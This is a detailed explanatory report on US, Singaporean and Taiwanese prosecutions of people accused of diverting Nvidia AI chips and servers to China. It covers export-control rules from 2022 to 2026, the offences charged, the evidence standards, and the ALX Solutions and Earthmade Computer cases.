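# Criminal prosecutions of AI chip smuggling networks since 2023

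## The export rules and the crimes charged

Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to export the most capable artificial intelligence chips to China. Prosecutors in the United States, Singapore and Taiwan have since charged people and companies over chips and servers that were allegedly sent or bound there despite this rule. The hardware comes from Nvidia, the Californian company whose chips most AI developers use. In many cases, prosecutors describe a front company, often in Southeast Asia, that posed as the buyer while the goods moved on to someone else. Sending controlled goods to a buyer or country other than the declared one is called diversion, and moving them through a third country on the way is called transshipment.

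Most of the cases are still open. Some defendants have pleaded guilty, while others deny the charges. The evidence also matters outside the criminal courts, because if governments ever agreed to limit AI development, they would need to know where the chips are. An international monitor, set up by several states to check compliance, would have to find out without police powers to search a warehouse, seize a phone or arrest anyone.

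### The hardware and the reasons for control

Graphics processing units, or GPUs, were originally designed to draw images on a screen. They contain thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time. This makes them well suited to training AI models, which consists largely of multiplying very large tables of numbers and splits easily into small calculations. The cases concern Nvidia's A100, H100 and H200 GPUs, and the newer B200 and B300.

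A server is a computer that holds several GPUs, often eight, along with ordinary processors, memory and network equipment. Quantities in many of the charges are stated in servers rather than chips, so totals from different cases may not be directly comparable. For example, a hundred eight-GPU servers contain 800 GPUs.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the export controls. It gave its reasons in the first chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). BIS wrote that China's armed forces were using advanced computing for planning, logistics and autonomous systems, and to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also wrote that the Chinese state was using advanced computing to monitor its citizens. In the rule's section on chipmaking, BIS added that China deliberately mixes civilian and military industry,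 which makes it hard to tell who will use a given item.

BIS controlled the chips by destination, so prosecutors do not have to show that an army used them. Exporting an H100 to China without a licence is a violation whether the chip goes to a web company's data centre in Shanghai or to a weapons laboratory.

### The licence rules, 2022 to 2026

The October 2022 rule created one control category for the chips and another for computers containing them. It required a licence to send either to China, and BIS would review most applications under a "presumption of denial". The requirement covered exports from the United States, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers inside China. BIS also extended it to certain foreign-made goods that depend on US technology, which matters because factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's chips.

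The first thresholds combined a chip's speed with the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly and so fell outside the rule. BIS extended the rule to cover such chips a year later.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect on November 17, 2023. It extended licence requirements to more destinations, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, and to companies headquartered in China or with a Chinese ultimate parent, wherever they operate. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand were not among the listed destinations, so an exporter could still ship H100s to a Malaysian buyer without a licence if the buyer was not Chinese-owned and the chips were staying in Malaysia.

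In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Some exporters then wondered whether the older rule on Chinese-owned companies abroad had lapsed too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, states that the older rule had applied continuously since November 2023.

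On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* set out the details on January 15, 2026, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to a set performance level.

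The main limit is a "total processing performance" below 21,000. This measure is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. On Nvidia's specifications, the H200 comes to just under 16,000 and the B200 to about 36,000, so the earlier restrictions still applied to the newest chips. Exporters must also certify, among other things, that China and Macau will receive no more than half the volume that US customers do, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.

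None of this legalised the trade that prosecutors were pursuing. An H200 sale to China still needs a licence, and the easier review covers only direct exports from the United States. Reexports to China from a country such as Malaysia still face the presumption of denial. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* reports that the president made his announcement on the same day that prosecutors in Houston made public a guilty plea over smuggled H100s and H200s. Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis told the outlet that prosecutors must still pursue violations of the law as it stood at the time.

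The latest change affects the Southeast Asian routes. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department released the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees "an unacceptable risk of diversion". Buyers with a US headquarters or US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. BIS also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

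The rule took effect on November 19, with a conditional 30-day allowance for goods already on the way, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule's other main part covers Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad instead of buying chips. Exporters now need a licence for hardware they know will go to a data centre supplying such companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H200s.

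### How a lawful shipment becomes a crime

Before November 2026, a seller could legally ship H100 servers from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur without a licence. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors in one Los Angeles case accept that the declared destinations, Malaysia and Singapore, required no licence at the time. But US controls still apply after the goods leave the country. If the Malaysian buyer sends the servers on to Shenzhen, that is a reexport and needs its own licence. If the American seller knew from the start that the servers were going to Shenzhen, the first leg legally counts as an export to China, even if the paperwork lists Malaysia as the destination. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section for export violations also forbids anyone to sell, store, finance or forward controlled goods while knowing that a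 violation is about to occur. Whether a shipment to Malaysia is a crime when it leaves the US can therefore depend on what the seller knows.

Under the new requirement, exporting chips to the five countries without a licence is itself a violation, whereas previously the violation came later. A front company there would now have to pose as an American company, lie to obtain a licence, or move to a country the requirement does not cover.

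BIS can carry out a post-shipment verification to check where goods went. Its officials visit the place named in the export papers and look for the equipment, ideally checking serial numbers against the seller's records. The U.S. Code gives the Commerce Department this power along with much stronger ones, including the power to compel testimony, search and seize goods, run undercover operations and make arrests. Visits in a foreign country generally depend on the host government's cooperation. A visit can show only that certain machines were at the site that day, assuming they are labeled correctly.

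### The offences

American prosecutors have mostly charged the five offences below. BIS and other agencies have investigated the cases, sometimes through a joint strike force. Singapore's courts do not enforce US export rules, and prosecutors there have used the country's own fraud law.

**Conspiracy to violate the Export Control Reform Act.** This 2018 law is the legal basis for the chip rules. Prosecutors must prove that two or more people agreed to export, reexport or transfer controlled goods without the required licence, and that the defendant joined the agreement wilfully. The agreement itself is the crime, so prosecutors don't have to prove that any chips were shipped. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, the same as for a completed violation. A convicted person also forfeits the goods, the proceeds and any property used in the offence.

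**Smuggling.** The U.S. Code's *Smuggling goods from the United States* section covers anyone who "fraudulently or knowingly" exports, or tries to export, goods contrary to any US law or regulation. It also covers people who buy, hide or move the goods beforehand, knowing they are meant for illegal export. The maximum sentence is 10 years in prison, or 5 for conspiracy to smuggle under the general conspiracy law. The goods must be leaving the United States, so a server shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to Malaysia would fall outside this offence. This is probably one reason prosecutors take care to say where a manufacturer assembled its machines.

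**False export filings.** Exporters use an electronic system to tell the government what they are shipping, what it is worth and who will receive it. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties for unlawful export information activities*, anyone who knowingly submits false or misleading information in these filings faces up to 5 years in prison or a $10,000 fine per violation, or both. Prosecutors have to prove that the entry was false and that the defendant knew it, but not that the chips reached China.

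**Conspiracy to defraud the United States** requires an agreement to obstruct a federal agency's lawful work by deceit, and at least one act by a conspirator to carry it out. The government need not have lost any money. In chip cases, the obstructed work is the enforcement of export controls. The maximum sentence is 5 years, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, which announced the charges over servers from the manufacturer Supermicro.

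Prosecutors can prove **money laundering** in two ways. One is to show that someone moved the proceeds of a crime to disguise them or keep the scheme going. The other is to show that someone sent money into or out of the United States to promote a crime such as smuggling. In the second case, the money can come from a legal source, so a Chinese customer's advance payment may be enough if it was meant to fund an illegal export. The maximum sentence is 20 years, according to CyberScoop.

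These figures are ceilings for each count. Actual sentences are usually far shorter.

### Wilfulness

Exporting chips without a required licence is a crime punishable by prison under the Export Control Reform Act only if the violation is wilful. The Commerce Department can also impose a civil penalty of up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and the statute mentions no state of mind for civil penalties.

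The Act does not define "wilfully". In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about unlicensed gun dealing, the Supreme Court held that a person acts wilfully if he knows that his conduct is unlawful, even if he does not know which law he is breaking. Federal appeals courts have generally read export laws the same way. To be convicted, a chip broker must therefore have known that sending the goods to China was illegal, but he need not have heard of the control categories.

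A seller can therefore argue in his defence that he believed the Malaysian data centre was genuine, or that he had lost track of rules that changed repeatedly in four years. The second argument has some basis, since one commenter on the 2022 rule complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it. The Bureau of Industry and Security rejected that criticism but still simplified the text in its 2023 rule. In the same rule, it published five new "red flags", or warning signs of a suspect deal, and a seller who deliberately ignores such signs can still be guilty.

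Messages are important evidence because shipping records cannot settle what a seller believed. If a broker discusses delivery to China in a chat while his invoice names a buyer in Thailand, the chat is almost enough on its own to show what he believed. In the Supermicro case, the Department of Justice alleges that the defendants used encrypted messaging apps to discuss where in China the servers should go and how to hide this from the manufacturer's compliance team.

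False papers also suggest that a seller knew a sale was illegal, since people seldom invent an end user (the party that will really use the goods) for a sale they think is legal. On their own, they are weaker evidence than a frank message, because a trader may lie to avoid taxes or get around a manufacturer's limits on resale without thinking about export law. False papers can also be a separate offence.

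### From complaint to sentence

A US case often begins with a complaint, a sworn statement in which an investigator sets out the accusation. A judge must find probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the crime. This is well short of proof, and the defence has usually had no chance to reply.

To bring a serious federal charge, prosecutors then normally need an indictment from a grand jury, a panel of 16 to 23 citizens, at least 12 of whom must agree. The standard is again probable cause, and the panel generally hears only the prosecution's side. An indictment may be longer and more detailed than a complaint, but its claims have not been held to a stricter standard. The same is true of a superseding indictment, which replaces an earlier one and often adds defendants or facts. Before trial, the defence can ask the judge to throw out charges or evidence,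 and this sometimes succeeds. EconoTimes reviewed five US cases and found one ruling that excluded key evidence.

Most federal defendants who are convicted plead guilty. The judge must check that the plea is voluntary and that facts support it, but no jury weighs the evidence. A plea convicts only the defendant who enters it. His admissions are strong evidence about his own conduct but less reliable about other people's, because he may be hoping for a shorter sentence in return for his help. In the Supermicro case, EconoTimes reports that the broker Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026 and must provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, while the company's co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw has pleaded not guilty.

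At trial, the prosecution must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, and a jury must be unanimous to convict. An acquittal means that the evidence fell short of this standard, not that the chips stayed in Malaysia.

When a judge sets the sentence after a conviction or guilty plea, the standard of proof drops again. Disputed facts that affect the punishment, such as the value of the goods, generally need only be more likely than not. A judge can therefore base the sentence on a larger shipment than the jury found or the defendant admitted, as long as the term doesn't exceed the maximum for the offence.

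## The Disruptive Technology Strike Force and its early cases

BIS relies on the Justice Department to bring criminal charges for export violations. On February 16, 2023, four months after the first chip rule, the Justice and Commerce departments created the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to work on such cases together. Its task was to stop countries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from illegally acquiring advanced American technology. From the start, its concerns included AI, supercomputing, quantum computing, advanced manufacturing equipment and biosciences.

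### Members and methods

Matthew Olsen, head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, and Matthew Axelrod, head of export enforcement at BIS, led the strike force together. The other founding members were the FBI, Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) and 14 US Attorneys' offices, which prosecute federal crimes in their districts, according to the Justice Department's *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force*. The offices covered 12 metropolitan regions, including Los Angeles, San Jose, Houston, Atlanta and New York. Within a year the departments had added teams in North Carolina, Texas and Georgia, according to the Justice Department's *Disruptive Technology Strike Force Efforts in First Year* (2024). They had also brought in the Defense Criminal Investigative Service (DCIS), part of the Pentagon inspector general's office.

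*Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Matthew S. Axelrod Delivers Remarks* (Axelrod, 2024) describes the local teams as "operational cells" of agents and prosecutors. Analysts from several agencies support them from headquarters in Washington.

The departments planned to build cases with "advanced data analytics and all-source intelligence". All-source intelligence combines secret material, such as intercepted messages, with ordinary records, such as company registers. Little has been published about how the strike force does this, but Axelrod's speech partly explains how BIS chose its own cases. The bureau identified the goods, buyers and uses that worried it most, and began to judge managers partly on how many of their cases matched these priorities. The share of matching cases rose from 70% to more than 85% in a year.

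Bank reports were one source of leads. BIS and the Treasury gave banks key terms to use when reporting payments that looked like evasion of export controls. By December 2024, BIS analysts had read more than 1,400 such reports and acted on over 160, for example by sending agents a new lead or adding to an existing case.

In October 2024 BIS also began using a system, built with the National Security Agency, that checks every foreign party to a licence application against intelligence files. It can screen all of the roughly 40,000 applications BIS receives each year, whereas staff had screened about 800 by hand. But it would probably have missed a typical chip diversion through Malaysia, because sales there needed no licence at the time and there was no application to screen.

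### The first cases

The Justice Department (2023) announced the strike force's first five cases and four arrests on May 16, 2023. Two of the cases involved Russia. In one, prosecutors accused a Greek national of smuggling military and dual-use technology to Russia, including components used in quantum cryptography and nuclear weapons testing. In the other, they accused two Russians of illegally obtaining aircraft technology for Russian airlines. Two more cases involved former employees of American companies, one of them Apple, who were accused of stealing trade secrets and trying to take them to China. The defendant in the fifth case had allegedly used a sanctioned Chinese company to supply Iran with materials for weapons of mass destruction.

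Cases like these usually take longer than three months to build, so agents had probably opened most of them before the strike force existed.

By February 2024 the strike force had brought 14 cases, seven tied to Russia, four to China and three to Iran. None concerned AI chips. Several of the Russian cases involved semiconductors, but the Justice Department described the goods as microelectronics and parts for drones and guided missiles.

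The strike force's total had reached 26 cases by the end of 2024, according to *Export Enforcement*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's review of that year. BIS counted 15 cases for 2024 but did not itemise them all. Its list of the year's main enforcement actions included an arrest over AI trade secrets allegedly stolen from Google, but no case about exporting AI chips. On the public record, the strike force seems to have gone two years without such a case.

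Axelrod said the strike force had increased the number of such cases by 50% compared with the previous two years. The increase is decent evidence of effort, though some of the cases would presumably have gone ahead without the strike force. It doesn't measure how much technology got through. Olsen conceded that "we're not going to get to zero", CyberScoop reported.

### The wait for AI chip charges

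In August 2025, 34 months after the first export controls, federal prosecutors in Los Angeles announced what appear to be the first public charges over AI chips. According to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, the two defendants had been exporting controlled technology through their company, ALX Solutions, since October 2022.

The other schemes' start dates probably explain much of the wait. The alleged conspiracy in a Tampa, Florida, case began in September 2023, but the first chips did not leave until October 2024 or later, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). The Houston businessman Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty over exports that began in October 2024, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech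 Smuggling Network*. In the Supermicro case, the Justice Department dates the suspect purchases to 2024 and 2025. Chinese companies could lawfully buy Nvidia's slower A800 and H800 until November 2023, so they may have had less need for smugglers before then.

These are only the schemes investigators found, and other people may have smuggled chips undetected in 2022 and 2023. Prosecutors generally have five years to charge a federal crime, so more cases from that period could still appear.

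Charges could take years even when a scheme failed early. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* concerns three men who allegedly tried to buy servers for China in the name of Thai companies. Their first order had stalled by early 2024, and a second, placed that April, also failed. Prosecutors in Atlanta did not file complaints until March 2026, relying partly on text messages from 2023 and 2024.

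| Case | Period of the charged conduct | Charges made public | Months from start to charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles | October 2022 to July 2025 | August 2025 | 34 |
| Tampa | September 2023 to November 2025 | November 2025 | 26 |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Houston | October 2024 to May 2025 | December 2025 | 14 |
| Supermicro, New York | 2024 to 2025 | March 2026 | 15 to 26 |
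| Atlanta | From May 2023 | March 2026 | 34 |

These gaps include any time before the authorities noticed the scheme, so the investigations were probably shorter. In the Tampa case, agents blocked the third and fourth shipments, so they knew about the scheme before they arrested anyone. In Los Angeles, agents searched the ALX office and seized the defendants' phones only about a week before announcing the arrests.

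BIS has few enforcement staff for the amount of trade it polices. In December 2024 Axelrod had about 150 agents and 40 analysts. There were more than 32 million exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) in 2021, or more than 200,000 for each of those agents. Funded enforcement positions had risen from 171 in 2013 to 247 in 2024, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. But about 9% of positions across BIS were vacant.

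The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked Congress for $303 million for fiscal year 2026 in its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). It received $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that his enforcement staff had "more cases and leads than they can handle". In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) wrote that the enforcement unit currently had 299 positions and $122 million, and asked for 669 positions and $301 million.

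BIS has an incentive to describe itself as overworked when it asks for money. GAO found that BIS had not done a bureau-wide staffing plan since 2016 and did not give the auditors the model behind its more recent estimates. Still, Gregory Dunlap, who used to run the BIS office in Los Angeles and is now outside the bureau, also said that more funding could let it investigate faster and look at more exporters, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025).

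But thin staffing would slow every kind of case, and the strike force brought 26 others in the meantime. The agencies' choice of cases probably mattered as much. Axelrod acknowledged that every investigation BIS takes on "carries with it an implicit choice not to do others". Congress gave BIS an extra $22 million because of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and half of the strike force's first-year cases concerned Russia. BIS also had help from the FBI on four of the five chip cases in the table.

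At the end of 2024, BIS had 11 export control officers in nine locations outside the United States. Kessler put the number of enforcement officials overseas at 25 in 2026, possibly counting a wider group, and wanted 65. During 2024, BIS completed more than 1,440 end-use checks in 60 countries with help from foreign governments. These covered all kinds of dual-use goods and included checks on buyers before BIS granted a licence as well as post-shipment verifications.

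More officers in Southeast Asia would probably have caught some diversions sooner, but a visit can fail to detect one. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the broker Ting-Wei Sun and an associate prepared dummy servers for a Commerce Department inspection, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers. The first Atlanta order fell through without any visit by an officer, after the chip manufacturer could not verify the Thai end user.

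Courts can seal charges and pleas while an investigation continues. Hsu pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025, and the public learned of it in December. That delay was only two months, and his plea came after the ALX arrests anyway. Older cases may still be sealed, but nothing made public so far suggests that secrecy accounts for much of the 34 months.

Kessler also blamed the previous administration, telling Congress that penalties for export violations had been "anemic". He pointed out that BIS penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The increase would look much smaller if he had compared 2025 with 2023, when BIS fined the disk drive maker Seagate $300 million. These are civil penalties, which have little bearing on how quickly prosecutors charged chip smugglers. In four of the five cases, the charged conduct ran into 2025, so the previous administration could not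 have charged those schemes in full before it left office.

### The strike force after January 2025

Neither department appears to have announced that the strike force has closed or confirmed that it still operates under that name. GAO's June 2025 report mentions it as a BIS initiative, but the auditors had been gathering material since February 2024, so this may reflect what BIS told them before the change of administration. A few weeks later, the New York Law Journal's *In the Strike Zone* predicted that the Trump administration would keep up aggressive export enforcement. In July 2026, Kessler listed his enforcement unit's recent successes, including the Supermicro indictment, without mentioning the strike force.

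The Justice Department did not mention the strike force either when it announced the five chip cases in the table. It credited individual agencies instead: BIS in all five, the FBI in four, HSI in three and DCIS in two. In 2023 and 2024, the department had announced groups of cases under the strike force's name. Without an official statement, none of the five can safely count as a strike force case, even though they involve the kind of technology it was set up to protect.

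The agencies still work together. *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), the Justice Department's announcement of another Los Angeles arrest in October 2026, includes comments from senior FBI, DCIS and BIS officials. Four of the five earlier cases came from US Attorneys' offices that had joined the strike force at its launch. The fifth came from Tampa, whose office was neither a founding member nor one of the three teams added in the first year. The strike force's name may simply have fallen out of use while much the same group of investigators and prosecutors carried on.

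## Two Los Angeles resellers: ALX Solutions and Earthmade Computer

Federal prosecutors in Los Angeles have charged three people behind two small computer resellers in the San Gabriel Valley, east of the city. ALX Solutions, in El Monte, had three known employees. Earthmade Computer, in City of Industry, belonged to Greg Lui, who allegedly sent more than $300 million worth of servers to China. Both companies declared destinations that needed no licence at the time, so the cases depend on what happened to the hardware afterwards and what the sellers knew. None of the three defendants appears to have pleaded guilty or received a verdict.

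### ALX Solutions

Agents arrested Shiwei Yang on August 2, 2025, and Chuan Geng surrendered later that day. Both were 28-year-old Chinese nationals living near Los Angeles. The complaint charges them with violating the Export Control Reform Act between October 2022 and July 2025, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California. ALX was founded in 2022, shortly after the first chip rule. The timing suggests that it may have been set up to evade the rule, but it could also have been set up to profit from the general boom in AI hardware.

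Geng handled the company's finances and Yang was its secretary, according to court documents described in the BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China*. The third employee was a chief executive whom the documents do not name. Prosecutors say all three had "full decision-making authority and shipment coordination", but the complaint charges only Geng and Yang. The claim about authority probably matters most for Yang, because a secretary could argue that she only followed instructions.

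ALX bought more than 200 Nvidia H100s from the server maker Supermicro between August 2023 and July 2024, Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported from the complaint. It told Supermicro that the end users were in Singapore and Japan. Prosecutors also accuse the pair of exporting GeForce RTX 4090s, gaming graphics cards powerful enough to need a licence for export to China.

The number of chips ALX allegedly diverted is quite uncertain because the published figures are hard to reconcile. One ALX invoice from 2023 was for more than $28.4 million, and prosecutors put the whole trade at "tens of millions of dollars", but 200 H100s would probably have cost well under $10 million. (In the Earthmade case, 27 servers cost about $7.6 million, or roughly $35,000 per GPU if each server held eight.) The invoice may have included other equipment, ALX may have placed the order before August 2023, or the complaint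 may list boards or servers holding several GPUs as single items.

Investigators reviewed export records, business records and company websites. They identified a shipment in December 2024 and at least 20 earlier ones, all to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Freight forwarders arrange transport for other businesses and rarely need AI servers themselves. The published accounts mention no shipment to Japan, although ALX had named Japanese end users to Supermicro.

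ALX received payments from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024. These payments suggest that the real customers were not the ones in the export records. They don't prove that the chips went to China, because trading companies sometimes pay for goods that they want delivered elsewhere. Prosecutors also stress that the companies receiving the goods never paid ALX, but this alone is weak evidence, because a forwarder does not normally pay for the cargo it handles.

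By January 2024, the 2023 rule restricted exports to customers headquartered in China even if the chips stayed in Malaysia. The complaint, however, accuses Geng and Yang of exporting to China itself.

ALX had told Supermicro that the customer for the $28.4 million invoice was in Singapore. A US export control officer there could not confirm that the chips had arrived, and found no such company at the address on record. Investigators concluded, "It appears that ALX Solutions shipped the Nvidia products to different end users."

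This is strong evidence that the stated customer was false, because a real company buying $28 million worth of servers should be easy to find. It is weaker evidence of where the chips went, because the officer could establish only that they were not where they should have been.

US customs officers checked the December 2024 shipment, the BBC reported. It contained H100s and RTX 4090s, and prosecutors say ALX had labelled it falsely. They did not make clear in their announcement what the label said, but it presumably described goods under looser controls.

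If the chips had been staying in Singapore or Malaysia, ALX would have had little export-control reason to disguise them. A false label therefore fits the prosecution's account, although exporters also misdescribe valuable goods to save on duties or insurance, or to deter thieves. Prosecutors also point out that ALX never applied for a licence, but that adds little on its own because the declared destinations didn't require one.

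In late July 2025, investigators searched the ALX office and seized both defendants' phones. Prosecutors say the phones contained messages about sending controlled chips to China through Malaysia to evade US export law. Of the evidence made public, these messages bear most directly on whether the defendants acted wilfully.

The prosecutors' announcement summarises the messages without quoting them, so "to evade" may be their own reading of a conversation that a defence lawyer would read differently. The messages also have to be admissible. A judge excluded key evidence in one of the five chip cases that EconoTimes reviewed, though the outlet did not say which.

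The complaint does not charge Supermicro or Nvidia. Supermicro told the BBC that it was "firmly committed" to complying with export controls and would cooperate with the authorities, but declined to comment on an ongoing case. Nvidia said it sells to well-known partners who help ensure that sales comply with the rules. It added that "even relatively small exporters and shipments" face thorough scrutiny, and that diverted products would get no service, support or updates.

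The ALX case raises questions about that scrutiny. If the complaint is right, a newly formed company with three employees placed a $28.4 million order for a customer who was not at the stated address, and kept buying H100s until July 2024. Supermicro may have checked ALX and been misled by convincing documents. The complaint gives only the investigators' side, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that Supermicro knew of any diversion.

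Geng and Yang appeared in court on August 4, 2025, and entered no pleas. A magistrate judge released Geng on a $250,000 bond and scheduled a detention hearing for Yang on August 12. The arraignment, where defendants normally enter a first plea, was due on September 11. Prosecutors do not appear to have announced a plea, verdict or dismissal since then.

The BBC could not immediately find lawyers for either defendant. It also asked for a statement from ALX-Cloud, a cloud computing business whose website describes it as an ALX subsidiary. Neither defendant seems to have responded publicly to the evidence.

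### Earthmade Computer

A federal grand jury indicted Lui, 38, on September 29, 2026. The court unsealed the indictment after agents arrested him on October 1, according to IANS's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026). He faces one count each of conspiracy to violate export laws, smuggling, and conspiracy to launder money.

Prosecutors say Lui and others used Earthmade in 2023 and 2024 to buy servers and ship them to countries including Malaysia and Singapore, from where they went on to China. The group allegedly gave American manufacturers false documents naming acceptable end users in countries that needed no licence. MyNewsLA.com's *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026) describes one order from the indictment in detail:

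1. In January 2024, Lui sent an American manufacturer a purchase order for 27 servers worth about $7.6 million.
2. He and an alleged co-conspirator arranged to ship them from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur.
3. The packing list showed that the servers contained GPUs that needed a licence for China.
4. In March 2024, a co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian government official to say that the 27 servers had moved on to a buyer based in China.

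If Lui read the packing list, it could help prosecutors show he knew these were not ordinary office servers. But someone shipping the same machines to a real Malaysian data centre would have used the same list, so it isn't evidence of where he expected them to end up.

The email is much more direct evidence. In it, an alleged member of the scheme told a foreign official, within about two months of the order, that these particular servers had gone to a Chinese buyer. The published accounts do not explain why the official was told about the shipment, whether Lui saw the email, or how American investigators obtained it. Lui could argue that his associate redirected the servers without telling him. In that case, it would matter a great deal who supplied the false information about the end user and whether Lui knew it was false.

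Prosecutors may also have to justify using the email against Lui. Under the federal rules of evidence, they can generally use one conspirator's statement against another if the speaker made it during the conspiracy and to further it. An email that got a Malaysian official to drop a query might qualify, but a frank admission made after the official had discovered the group's deception might not. Prosecutors could then look for another way to introduce it.

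The $7.6 million order is also only about 2.5% of the alleged $300 million total. Prosecutors have not published the number of servers they think Lui diverted, but at the same price, $300 million would buy a little over 1,000, or about 8,500 GPUs if each server held eight. To prove a trade of that size, prosecutors will need similar records for many other orders. They could convict Lui of the conspiracy with far less evidence, although the proven value could affect his sentence.

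Earthmade received more than $176 million from two companies based in Malaysia between January and October 2024, according to the indictment, or a little under 60% of the alleged $300 million. Customers may have paid the rest in 2023 or from other countries. The two figures also may not be comparable, since the $300 million is for servers and the $176 million is a total of payments.

MyNewsLA.com describes the two companies as "involved in shipments", while Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, calls them shipping companies. It would be very strange for a shipping company to pay $176 million for cargo, and a bank might have noticed. If the two were computer buyers that also arranged transport, the payments would have looked like ordinary trade.

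The payments may also be part of the basis for the money laundering charge. If prosecutors argue that the $176 million was sent to fund illegal exports, they would have to prove that purpose, but they would not have to trace the money to an earlier offence.

Prosecutors did not name the company that made the servers. Kovar found that Earthmade's website offered many Supermicro-based servers and one from Dell, and that Earthmade also appeared to resell Nvidia products. These findings don't establish who made the 27 servers in the January order.

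Kovar asked Lui, Earthmade and Supermicro for comment. A call to Earthmade reached a recording asking the caller to leave a message for "Greg". Prosecutors expected Lui to make his first court appearance and be arraigned within a day of his arrest, but no plea from him appears to be public.

### The FBI's statement about the buyer

Roman Rozhavsky, who heads the FBI's Counterintelligence and Espionage Division, went further than the prosecutors when they announced the arrest. In his account of the FBI's findings, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, "the Chinese government" was the alleged buyer of hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of American AI technology.

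The published accounts of the indictment contain little to support this. They mention a "China-based buyer" for the 27 servers, which could equally be a government body, a private internet company or a trader planning to resell. They name no ministry, military unit or state-owned company. Neither of the two senior prosecutors quoted in the same announcement said that Lui had sold to the Chinese government. Bill Essayli, the chief federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, spoke of servers smuggled "to China".

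Rozhavsky may have had evidence that prosecutors chose to leave out. They don't need to identify the buyer to convict Lui, because the export rule applies to everyone in China, and they might also prefer not to expose intelligence sources at a trial. But he may also have used "the Chinese government" loosely, to mean a state-owned company or Chinese buyers in general. His figure covers most or all of the alleged trade, while the only Chinese buyer in the published accounts took $7.6 million worth of servers.

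For now, the statement is an unproven claim by an investigating agency. Supporting evidence could emerge before trial, such as a contract, a delivery address or payments that lead through the Malaysian companies to a Chinese state body.

### How the export papers compared

Both companies allegedly deceived manufacturers about the end user, but their papers would have held up differently once the goods were on their way.

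| | ALX Solutions | Earthmade Computer |
|---|---|---|
| End user declared to the manufacturer | Customers in Singapore and Japan | Acceptable end users in countries that needed no licence |
| Where the goods went first | Freight and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia | Countries including Malaysia and Singapore |
| Description of the goods | Allegedly false label in December 2024 | Packing list that disclosed the controlled GPUs in the 27 servers |
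| Known payments | From Hong Kong and mainland China | More than $176 million from two Malaysian companies |
| Later record that contradicted the papers | Failed address check, customs check and phone messages | Email to a Malaysian official |

A customs officer could have caught ALX's December 2024 shipment at the port by comparing the label with the contents. Earthmade's 27 servers matched their packing list, were going to Kuala Lumpur as the shipping arrangements indicated, and needed no licence for export there. The alleged lie was about who would use them, which inspecting the shipment could not have revealed.

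Comparing sales papers with bank records would have raised suspicion about ALX but not Earthmade. ALX declared customers in Singapore and Japan but took money from China and Hong Kong. Supermicro had the stated end users, the government had the export records and the bank had the payments, but it isn't clear that anyone compared them before the investigation. Earthmade's goods went to Malaysia and at least $176 million came from Malaysia, so the same comparison would have made its trade look more legitimate, unless someone asked where the Malaysian companies got their money.

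An address check was enough to discredit ALX's stated customer in Singapore. A similar check might not have discredited Earthmade's trading partners, which could move $176 million in ten months and may well have had real offices. An officer who visited Kuala Lumpur soon after the 27 servers arrived might have found them there, but by the time of the March 2024 email they had reportedly gone to the Chinese buyer.

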